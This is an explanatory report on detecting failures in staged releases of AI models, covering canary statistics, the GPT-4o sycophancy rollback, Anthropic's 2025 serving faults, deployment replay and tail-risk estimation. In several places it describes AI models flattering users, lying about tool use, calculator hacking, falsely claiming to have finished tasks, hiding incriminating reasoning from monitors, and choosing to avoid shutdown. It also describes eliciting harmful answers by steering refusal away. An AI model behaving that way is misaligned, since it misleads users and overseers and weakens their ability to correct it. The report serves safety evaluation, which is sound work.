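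Successive versions of a model may be far from independent because they can share training data, tools and the software that supplies the date. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that different models' benchmark scores vary independently from date to date, even within the same family, which is mildly encouraging. But the changes were small, and two models with unrelated scores will still fail together if they both call the same faulty calendar tool.

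When leap day arrived in 2012, seven Azure clusters had just begun a software update, so most of their servers ran the old version and some ran the new. Both versions contained the leap-day bug, so the mixture gave no protection from it. Having two versions also complicated the repair.

Microsoft returned those seven clusters to an older version of the server software with the leap-day bug fixed. An update normally took many hours, but the engineers sent the repair to every server in the seven clusters at once. The package included a networking component made for the newer version, which disconnected every virtual machine in those clusters from the network, including healthy ones, along with services that other customers' applications depended on. The engineers had first tried the repair on one server, where the virtual machines started normally, but they hadn't checked whether those machines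 could reach the network.

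## Deciding what to measure in the canary cohort

Microsoft tested the Azure repair on one server but missed the networking fault because nobody checked for it. A failure can likewise occur in a canary cohort during the observation window without anybody noticing. This lowers *r*, the detection sensitivity in the formula for prevention.

### What each measure can detect

| Measure | What it detects well | What it can miss |
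|---|---|---|
| Error rates and delays | Crashes, timeouts and slow answers | A harmful answer that arrives on time |
| User ratings and return visits | Changes that many users notice and dislike | Flattery, and mistakes that users can't recognise |
| Complaints | Kinds of failure that nobody planned for | Failures that users don't notice or don't report |
| Automated graders | Known faults within one answer, at high volume | Faults that the grading instructions leave out |
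| Human review | Subtle faults and problems that span a conversation | Rare failures, because people can read few answers |

Simple technical measures can detect many changes. Xia and colleagues found that 35% of rollouts to the two earliest groups of Microsoft Office users significantly changed a measure such as the crash rate. In 79% of those cases, the change was visible within three days.

Users' behavior can reveal problems that their comments don't. Volunteers praised the new default view in Word for Android, but Microsoft found a 13% rise in how often people switched to the other view within five seconds of opening a document. For a language model, a team could count how often users rephrase a question or undo an agent's edit.

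Complaints depend on users noticing a failure and wanting to report it. The image-sharing service Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules, and these estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). Some users don't report content they were looking for, and a user who enjoys flattery from a chatbot is unlikely to report it either.

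Human reviewers can recognise a subtle failure but seldom come across a rare one. If a failure affects one request in 100,000, the canary's first million answers contain about ten. A reviewer who reads 500 of those answers at random has a 0.5% chance of seeing a failure. If a filter first picks out 1,000 suspicious answers that include eight of the ten failures, reading 500 of those at random raises the chance above 99%.

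Pinterest similarly oversamples items that look risky and corrects for the skewed selection. Also reading some random answers can reveal a whole type of failure that the filter misses.

### The ChatGPT update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

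The offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but OpenAI says they did not explicitly flag sycophancy in their hands-on testing. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process included no evaluation that tracked sycophancy.

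OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the good results and launched the update because users in the trial had responded well. It later called the launch the wrong decision.

Press accounts describe a clearer warning. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarizes a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns, but the company overruled the team when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* adds that daily and weekly return rates had become the decisive measures of success. The accounts differ on how explicit the warning was, but in all of them the company gave more weight to the A/B results.

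The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI then watched early use and feedback for two days, after everyone already had the update. By Sunday, the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

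Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that users had begun to notice the excessive praise by the weekend. A behaviour that users notice within days is common, so the A/B test almost certainly contained many examples. If the share of flattering answers had risen from 10% to 15%, for example, grading about 940 answers from each version would have given a 95% chance of detecting the rise. OpenAI needed to measure sycophancy, because a larger A/B test would only have measured more precisely how much people liked the update.

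OpenAI's A/B test was also a poor check on the training because both relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users reward flattery, both the training and the test favour a flattering model.

Even a sycophancy score might have understated the problem if OpenAI had compared the update only with the previous version. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", which suggests the control group's version already had some of the same fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails in March from people who were having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT. Besides comparing versions, a team therefore needs to limit how much flattery it will accept from any version.

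After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches when imperfect measurements or testers' impressions suggest behaviour problems, even if A/B results look good. Both changes address what went wrong, but the optional early-testing phase it also planned for some updates may help less with sycophancy, since volunteers could enjoy the flattery as much as the users in the A/B test did.

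### What automated graders miss

An automated grader, usually another language model, can check far more answers for a behaviour such as sycophancy than people can, but the team has to find out which failures it misses.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in 100 generated conversations. The automated check that could block a release flagged none of the conversations.

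The grader had flagged many problems of this kind. It wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes described mistakes with the shopping cart or order confirmation. The grader could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it marked 113 of the 114 down for brand voice. The release check never used these scores and failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule.

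In one scenario, a customer fills a cart, mentions a dairy allergy and asks to confirm the order anyway. To judge the agent's reply, a grader has to compare the allergy with the items already in the cart, because scoring the tone of the last message can't reveal the danger.

The study covers one company's agent, so its detection rates may not apply elsewhere. But other teams could easily make the same mistakes of leaving a type of failure out of the grading instructions and calculating a score that no release rule uses. A team can test for both by putting known failures through the whole monitoring system and checking whether an alarm reaches a person.

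Graders also tend to be lenient. In about 60–65% of their errors, the three best small-model judges in *SLMJury* (2026) accepted a wrong answer. Adding judges may not help much, because they often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 84 cases in which a specialised grading model was confidently wrong. The median verdict of three language-model judges repeated 73 of those mistakes.

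Grading errors can make a real decline look smaller. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of an LLM judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. With that judge, a fall in true accuracy from 90% to 80% would appear as a fall from 84% to 78%. Detecting this smaller change takes more than three times as many graded answers as it would with error-free grading. If people label a sample of the same answers, the team can estimate the judge's two error rates and correct the measured accuracy.

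For rare failures, false flags are often a bigger problem than missed ones. Let *p* be the true failure rate, *r* the share of failures that the grader flags and *f* the share of acceptable answers that it flags by mistake. Then

flag rate = *r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

Dobi and colleagues point out that if 0.1% of items break a rule and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of all flags are false. Solving the equation for *p* gives the usual correction:

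*p* = (flag rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Zhang and colleagues note that when the grader flags nothing, and the measured rate is therefore zero, no correction can recover the true rate. The grader's error rates can also change with the model's style. If an update makes answers more confident and the grader is more lenient towards confident answers, a real decline could look like an improvement.

### How background flags increase the sample size

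Even if a grader treats both versions alike, its false flags can hide a small difference between them. Suppose it flags one answer in 10,000 from the old version, and the update adds a failure that affects one request in 100,000. On the first day of the 1% stage, the canary would average 110 flags in a million requests, and an equally large control group would average 100. Each count typically varies by about ten through chance alone, so a gap of ten could easily be due to chance.

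Let *b* be the background flag rate, *d* the rate the update adds and *n* the number of requests in each group. The average gap between the groups is *nd*. If flags are independent, the standard deviation of the gap is about √(*n*(2*b* + *d*)). For a reliable test, the average gap has to be several standard deviations wide, which requires

*n* ≈ (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × (2*b* + *d*) / *d*².

Here *z*₁ sets the chance of a false alarm and *z*₂ sets the chance of detecting a real increase. Both are 1.645 for a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 95% chance of detection (the test's statistical power). With the rates above, *n* is about 23 million requests in each group.

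Without background flags, the basic detection formula gives a 95% chance of at least one sighting in only 300,000 requests. The table shows how much the background matters when the update adds one failure in 100,000:

| Background flag rate | Requests in the canary | Time at the 1% stage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300,000 | 7 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.2 million | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23 million | 23 days |
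| 1 in 1,000 | 217 million | 7 months |

With a background flag rate of one in 10,000, a one-day test at the 1% stage has only about an 18% chance of detecting the added failures, even though there would be about 1,000 of them a day after full release. Detecting a failure half as common takes twice as many requests if there are no background flags, but nearly four times as many if background flags are much more common than the added failures.

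A control group many times the size of the canary adds little random variation to the comparison, so the canary needs about 12 million requests instead of 23 million.

Checking the flags can help much more. A reviewer could read all 110 from the first day and discard the false ones. If every background flag were false, this would return the team to the case in the first row of the table. Genuine failures that the old version also produces would remain as background.

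### Anthropic's three overlapping faults

In August and September 2025, three faults degraded Claude's answers, and Anthropic took weeks to distinguish them from ordinary noise. All three were in the infrastructure that serves the models, not in new model weights. Monitoring has to detect both kinds of fault, because users see worse answers either way.

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Fixed or rolled back |
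|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | From 4 September |
| Stray characters in answers | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| Faulty choice of the next token | 25–26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing fault initially sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a much longer context window. On 29 August, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing sent many more requests there. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. A canary that finished before 29 August would have measured the fault when it affected far fewer requests.

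Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's later messages were likely to go there too, so some people had repeated trouble while others had none. About 30% of Claude Code users who made requests during the period had at least one misrouted message. On Amazon's cloud platform, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%. Reports from different customers therefore contradicted one another.

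The faulty token selection came from a bug in the compiler, the software that translates the model's code for its chips. In December 2024, Anthropic had added a workaround for a related problem, which also happened to hide this bug. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem, and the bug appeared.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. The company normally releases changes to canary groups first, but it has not published the canary results for these changes. Its evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

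Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. They protect users by limiting engineers' access to conversations, especially ones users had not submitted as feedback, but this kept engineers from examining many of the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company had no clear way to link them to recent changes and didn't immediately suspect the routine traffic change. Recording the model version, server type and time with each complaint would make such links easier to find.

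Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. It also promised tools for investigating user feedback without sacrificing privacy. A new check looks for unexpected characters in answers. Thai text rarely belongs in a reply to an English question, so this check should rarely flag a working system, and even a few flags would be informative.

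Several small faults can together cause a rise in complaints. In October 2025, the team behind OpenAI's coding tool Codex investigated reports that the tool had become worse. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the team found no single large cause, but found several smaller problems and gradual shifts in behaviour. A team that stops investigating when it can't find one large fault could miss smaller ones like these.

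### How averages hide harm to a small group

Averages make a fault like the misrouting hard to detect. Suppose a grader accepts 80% of answers from the right servers and 60% of answers from the wrong ones. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall acceptance rate falls only from 80% to 79.84%. At the same 5% false-alarm rate and 95% power, detecting that change would take about 1.4 million graded answers from each version. Comparing the two types of server directly would take about 110 answers from each.

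An average can improve while results for one group get much worse. Suppose 0.5% of requests come from people in a mental health crisis, and an update raises the rate of harmful answers to them from 1% to 5%. If the rate for everyone else falls from 1% to 0.95%, the overall rate falls from 1% to 0.97%, and the dashboard shows a small improvement.

The Decoder reports that doctors have linked GPT-4o with psychotic delusions in some users. The Human Line Project, a victim-support group, has collected about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most involving GPT-4o. Nobody knows how many cases went unreported, but even 300,000 would be only 0.06% of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week, too few to change an average satisfaction score much.

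The average can also stay the same when the worst outcomes become more frequent. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, give an example from Netflix, which measures how long a video takes to start. An update could make very long delays more common without changing the average. Those delays matter most to people with slow connections, who are already the most likely to give up. Netflix therefore compares the whole distribution of delays in the canary and the control.

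For a language model, a team can report results separately by language, customer type, server type and conversation length, and track the worst answers as well as the average score. It should choose these groups before looking at the results, since almost any update will look bad in some group if the team checks enough of them.

### Repeated checks and many measures

Most standard statistical tests are designed for a single look at the result, but engineers running a canary want to look all the time so that they can stop a bad update early. Each extra look increases the chance of mistaking random variation for a failure. If the team checks a standard two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate at ten evenly spaced times, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%.

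Measuring many things also makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent measures, each tested at the 5% level, a harmless update has a 64% chance of triggering at least one alarm. Xia and colleagues used a stricter 1% level to reduce false alarms, but with 20 independent measures, the chance of at least one would still be 18%. Lindon and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms make developers trust the canary less and lead them to look for faults that don't exist.

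The simplest correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of measures. With 20 measures, the threshold for each is 0.25%. In the earlier example, this raises the required sample in each group from 23 million requests to about 42 million. A team that corrects strictly but keeps the same sample will miss more real failures. It can reduce the number it misses by choosing a few main measures in advance and using the others only to decide what to examine more closely. If one of the others looks bad, the team can test it again on the next day's data.

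Sequential tests correct for repeated looks by requiring stronger evidence from the start. The method Lindon and colleagues describe draws a curve for each version showing the share of measurements below each value. It puts an uncertainty band around each curve, wide enough to remain valid however often the team checks. The software raises an alarm when the bands separate in the harmful direction. It can also end the test when the bands are narrow enough to show that any difference is too small to matter.

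This method took about 65 seconds to detect that Netflix videos were starting more slowly, and about 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing on several devices. The company's earlier method would have taken at least 30 minutes in each case. Stopping an update this soon protects many users in the canary, as well as everyone who would have received it later.

A test that allows repeated checking needs more data than one that allows a single look. With a million measurements and a 5% error rate, Lindon and colleagues' formulas give a sequential band about twice as wide as the band for a single look, so reaching the same precision takes about four times as much data. The test finds a large fault quickly when measurements arrive quickly, but it takes longer for a rarely used device.

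For rare flags, a team can use a sequential test that compares counts, such as the one in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020). If both groups have the same amount of traffic and the versions are equally good, each flag is equally likely to come from either group. In the earlier example, the canary would supply 52.4% of the flags instead of 50%. Even a test that checks the data only once needs nearly 5,000 flags to detect that difference reliably. A sequential test can stop early if the update is much worse than expected, but it still needs many flags to detect a difference this small.

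### Investigating a single severe event

A single event cannot be statistically significant in a comparison of counts. If the canary and control have equal traffic, the event has a 50% chance of occurring in the canary even when both versions are equally likely to cause it. The smallest result that could pass a one-sided test at the 5% level is five events in the canary and none in the control, which has a 1 in 32 probability of happening by chance. Teams should act on severe failures, such as an agent deleting a customer's database, before five have occurred.

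One credible report of a severe event has to be enough to start an investigation. Before the rollout, the team can list which events count as severe, such as an unauthorised payment or encouragement of suicide. Microsoft's rollout system could automatically shut down an update after a dramatic fall in a key measure, but one deleted database would hardly change a measure averaged over thousands of users.

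Investigators should first establish what happened. They need the conversation, tool calls, model version and settings, so the monitoring system has to save these before anything goes wrong. Reviewers may find that the user misunderstood the result or had authorised the action. In one of Zhang and colleagues' reviews, 147 suspected defects went through a second step meant to refute them, and only 85 were confirmed.

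If the event was real, the team can recreate it in an isolated environment and run both versions repeatedly. Suppose the new version repeats the harmful action in eight of 20 attempts and the old version in none. If the versions were equally likely to fail, a result this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in 500 times. The team would then have strong evidence within hours of a single canary event, without exposing another customer to the fault. If both versions repeat the action, the update didn't introduce the problem, but the public is already exposed to it through the old version.

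A failed attempt to reproduce an event is weaker evidence. With Anthropic's compiler bug, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug's behaviour changed depending on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic couldn't reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 after an extensive investigation, but rolled back the change for that model anyway.

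## Testing for failures the cohort is unlikely to show

A team can rerun a severe event in isolation only after someone has seen it. To look for failures that the canary will probably never produce, the team can replay old conversations through the new model, estimate the probability of answers too rare to have appeared yet, or search for conditions that make the model fail. The team can start all three before any user has the update.

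### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls its replay method Deployment Simulation. Williams and colleagues give the procedure in five steps:

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep the conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real service.
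3. An automated audit looks through the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Researchers fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and measure how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders measure the rate in real conversations, which shows how good the forecast was.

By replaying past users' conversations, the team can test the model without guessing which situations to include or showing users the bad answers. The model also has trouble telling replayed conversations from real ones. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation was a test, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 98.9–100% of conventional tests.

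### How good the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task. Williams and colleagues compared replay with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made up of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. That test covers nine of the 20 kinds.

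Across three releases, the real rate in these nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), while Challenging Prompts, the older test, predicted seven (54%). Three of the older test's six misses were for extremist content, where its failure rate stayed at 0.0% and so did not indicate a direction.

In the 14 cases with smaller changes, replay predicted the direction correctly eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times, both little better than chance. A team cares most about large changes, but it doesn't know before release which changes will be large, so the 92% overstates how often it could trust a predicted direction.

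OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold for the predicted rates. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big.

A team could also forecast by assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, replay came closer than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but had no overall advantage on the study's main score (p = 0.66). Many rates had barely changed, which makes the assumption hard to beat. Where the rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, replay was closer in eight of 11 categories. These five categories show how much the quality varied:

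| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which the no-change assumption would have missed. For calculator hacking, replay predicted a sixfold fall, but the rate more than tripled, making the forecast a 21-fold underestimate. A team that relied on this forecast would have believed the update was fixing a problem it was making worse. Williams and colleagues suspect most such errors arose because their replay software sampled from the model differently from the live service, and they have since corrected this.

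The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the software and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone saw the real rates. But a team deciding on the launch would have had only the March forecasts, which also failed to beat the no-change assumption.

The researchers found that their audit for new kinds of misbehaviour would have caught calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before release. This is the audit's only success so far. They found no new kinds in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. That rules out only kinds that occur in more than about one in 35,000 conversations, and only if the audit never misses a kind that occurs ten times or more. At the example service, one in 35,000 would be nearly 2,900 failures a day.

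### What replay leaves out

OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would occur 500 times a day at the example service and about five times on the first day of the 1% stage. At this scale, replay is less sensitive to rare failures than the canary. Its main benefit is that it can reveal fairly common failures without exposing anyone to them.

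More replays would let the team detect rarer failures, but detecting a one-in-ten-million failure would take about 30 million replies, as many as the canary requests needed to detect it. The team would have to pay to generate and grade them all.

Replay also tests only one new reply at a time. It can show what the new model would write at turn 50 of a long conversation, but the old model wrote the first 49 replies, so a fault that builds up through the new model's own replies can't develop. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates. That is unsurprising for the 20 categories in the study, because the graders judged only the last reply, but it gives little assurance that replaying one reply would reveal a failure that takes a week of use to appear.

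Agents are harder to replay because they act through tools. If an untested model could use live tools during a replay, it might delete real files. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model invent the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. To make the responses realistic, they gave the second model:

- the original conversation
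- a copy of the code as it stood at the time
- a database of past tool responses
- read-only access to network services

A judge model then compared the real and simulated endings of a task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The result is promising, but GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the basis of the judge, so the judge may have missed mistakes that a different model would detect.

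OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is encouraging, but 54,000 tasks are too few to provide much evidence about a failure that occurs in fewer than one task in 18,000.

The number of flags also depends on how much evidence the graders can see. For misbehaviour such as deception, OpenAI's graders read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in this reasoning. OpenAI's other alignment tests also favoured Astra, so the improvement is probably real, but flags could have dropped partly because Astra's reasoning reveals less.

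Sheahan and Carroll replayed public conversations from WildChat and measured how the error changed when graders could not see the model's reasoning. The average error for misalignment rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. It is hard to tell from the final answer alone whether a model is concealing uncertainty.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries in a sample

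Replay counts only the bad answers a model actually gives. Jones and colleagues instead use each query's elicitation probability, which is its chance of producing the unwanted answer. A thousand queries may all receive safe answers, but some will have been more likely than others to produce a bad one. The pattern among the highest probabilities can suggest how high the maximum would be in a much larger group of queries.

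The method first converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, implies that for many distributions the logarithm of this share falls along an approximately straight line at high scores:

log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*.

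The slope *a* is negative because fewer queries have higher scores. Let *Q* be the score that only one query in *n* exceeds. Then *S*(*Q*) = 1/*n*, so

log(1/*n*) = *aQ* + *b*.

Because log(1/*n*) = −log *n*, solving for *Q* gives

*Q* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.

Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the sample, insert the number of queries they expect after release and convert the result, *Q*, back to a probability with *p* = e^(−e^(−*Q*)). Equation 5 in the paper has log *n* − *b* instead of log *n* + *b*, which is probably a misprint because it doesn't follow from the line above it.

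Suppose a team tests 1,000 queries. One in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. A line through these two points has *a* ≈ −8.0 and *b* ≈ −22.4, and it gives these forecasts:

| One query in | Has an elicitation probability above | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
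| 10 million | 11% | Forecast |

With the sign as printed, the formula would give 97% for the first row, where the team measured 0.01%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or about 250-fold. Increasing the sample from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the typical error nearly fivefold.

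The forecasts were within tenfold of the truth 72% of the time. If the 50-fold average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than a thousandfold on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. This is more reassuring, because an underestimate is the more dangerous mistake for someone approving a release.

They also tried the method on system prompts, which matter because businesses write many different ones. They generated 100,000 prompts and forecast how likely the worst would be to make a model choose an option such as avoiding shutdown. The average error was five percentage points, but it was 14 points when no prompt in the test sample had made the bad choice more likely than not. That is the case where a team would most need a forecast. The questions were multiple choice, so these results may not apply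 to agents that act freely.

A team could also use the method during a rollout. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among live queries as a measure of how close the model is to a failure. In a canary release, that number could rise before anyone receives a harmful answer.

### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe version

The forecast requires an elicitation probability for each query, and measuring a small one takes many sampled answers. If a query produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, a team needs about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing even one. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues avoided this sampling by calculating the probability of one particular harmful sentence. That calculation leaves out the many other ways a model can express the same harmful content.

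Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, take most of their samples from an unsafe version of the model. They create it by activation steering, which changes the model's internal activity while it writes. For harmful requests, they partly remove the pattern of activity associated with refusing. The altered model gives harmful answers far more often, and the researchers then correct for how much less likely the original model is to write each one:

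estimated probability = (1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*x*ᵢ) × *P*(*x*ᵢ)/*U*(*x*ᵢ).

Here *k* is the number of answers, and *h* is 1 for an answer that an automated judge classifies as harmful and 0 otherwise. *P* and *U* are the probabilities that the original and unsafe versions, respectively, would generate that answer.

Suppose the unsafe version gives 250 harmful answers out of 500, and each is 5,000 times as likely to come from the unsafe version as from the original. Each harmful answer then counts as 1/5,000. The sum is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimated rate of one harmful answer in 10,000 for the original model. If the team had sampled 500 answers from the original model instead, it would have had only a 5% chance of seeing a harmful one.

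A strongly steered model produces plenty of harmful answers, but many of them are ones the original model would almost never write, which makes the estimate erratic. Angell and colleagues therefore search for the steered version that should give the steadiest estimate. They can also blend the predictions of the original and steered models, or have the steered model begin an answer and the original finish it.

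Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The comparison used 10,000 ordinary answers per query, so it can't confirm estimates far below one in 10,000. For example, the estimate for one query to the model Phi-4 was five in a trillion, which is too low to check by ordinary sampling.

They then used the estimates to predict risk on new queries. They had 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, and used a random 30% of the paraphrases to forecast the worst case among the rest. The forecasts were close, but a random split puts paraphrases of the same requests in both groups, so the test mainly covered new wordings and is weaker evidence about new subjects.

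The method requires access to the model's weights, which a developer has but an outside tester usually doesn't. Any mistakes the judge makes also carry over into the results. Angell and colleagues tested the method only on single-turn requests to fairly small models that don't reason at length before they answer.

### A trigger in one query in ten million

Suppose one query in ten million contains a trigger, such as an unusual string in a file, that always makes the model fail. At the example service, this would cause ten failures a day.

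A replay of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including the trigger, the same as the first day of the 1% stage, and a replay of 200,000 has a 2% chance. Williams and colleagues use nearly the same example to explain why replay can't replace other tests for rare catastrophes.

Extrapolation does no better. A sample of 1,000 queries has a one in 10,000 chance of containing the trigger, and without it the sample shows only the tail for ordinary queries. If one ordinary query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in ten billion, and one in 1,000 has one above one in a billion, extending the line gives a probability of about one in 800,000 for the worst query in ten million, when the true value is 1.

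A model without the trigger would produce exactly the same sample, line and forecast. Measuring the ordinary queries more precisely can't help, because those measurements are already correct. The forecast relies on the worst queries being more extreme versions of those in the sample, but the trigger works differently from all of them.

Sampling from an unsafe version has the same limit. A single ordinary answer to the query with the trigger would reveal the failure, but the team would first have to find that query among ten million.

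These methods do help with a different kind of rare failure, in which each ordinary query has a small chance of getting a bad answer. If every query had an elicitation probability of one in ten million, the service would also have ten failures a day, but the team could in principle estimate that risk from a few hundred queries. Since both kinds of failure can occur at the same rate, a team can't choose a method from the rate alone.

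### Searching for failures on purpose

In a directed search, testers choose inputs that seem likely to cause failures, rather than inputs that represent ordinary use. A random 1% cohort would probably miss all five organisations with the unusual database and permissions. A test account with the same configuration would fail on its first request, but someone would have to think of creating it.

In red-teaming, people or other models try to make a system misbehave. One attempt per prompt can be very misleading. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 plainly worded harmful requests, first taking the single answer that the model's own word-by-word choices favoured, then sampling 10,000 answers to each:

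| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one, 10,000 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from errors by the judge. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even if the model never failed. The team should have people read the flagged answers before treating the right-hand column as a count of failures.

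Rewording a request can matter as much as repeating it. Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes. The most effective of 25 ordinary paraphrases raised that to 19%. A red team with a fixed budget might do better trying many wordings several times each than trying one elaborate prompt once.

Forecasts can also help the team decide how to spend its budget. Jones and colleagues considered a red team choosing between generating many prompts with a cheap model and fewer with an expensive one. Using their extrapolation, they picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a hundredfold, they picked the better one 79% of the time.

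To test for failures that appear late, the team can run long synthetic sessions in which one model plays the user, as Salmani and Lewis did. The team can also script a session with a particular history. For example, a session that sat idle for more than an hour and then continued for 20 turns would have met the conditions for the Claude Code bug that erased the model's reasoning.

A single overall score can hide what such sessions reveal. Anthropic's Petri tool generates long synthetic conversations to look for serious misbehaviour, such as deception or resistance to oversight. Sheahan and Carroll compared its ranking of 11 models with a ranking from ordinary WildChat conversations, most very short. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs.

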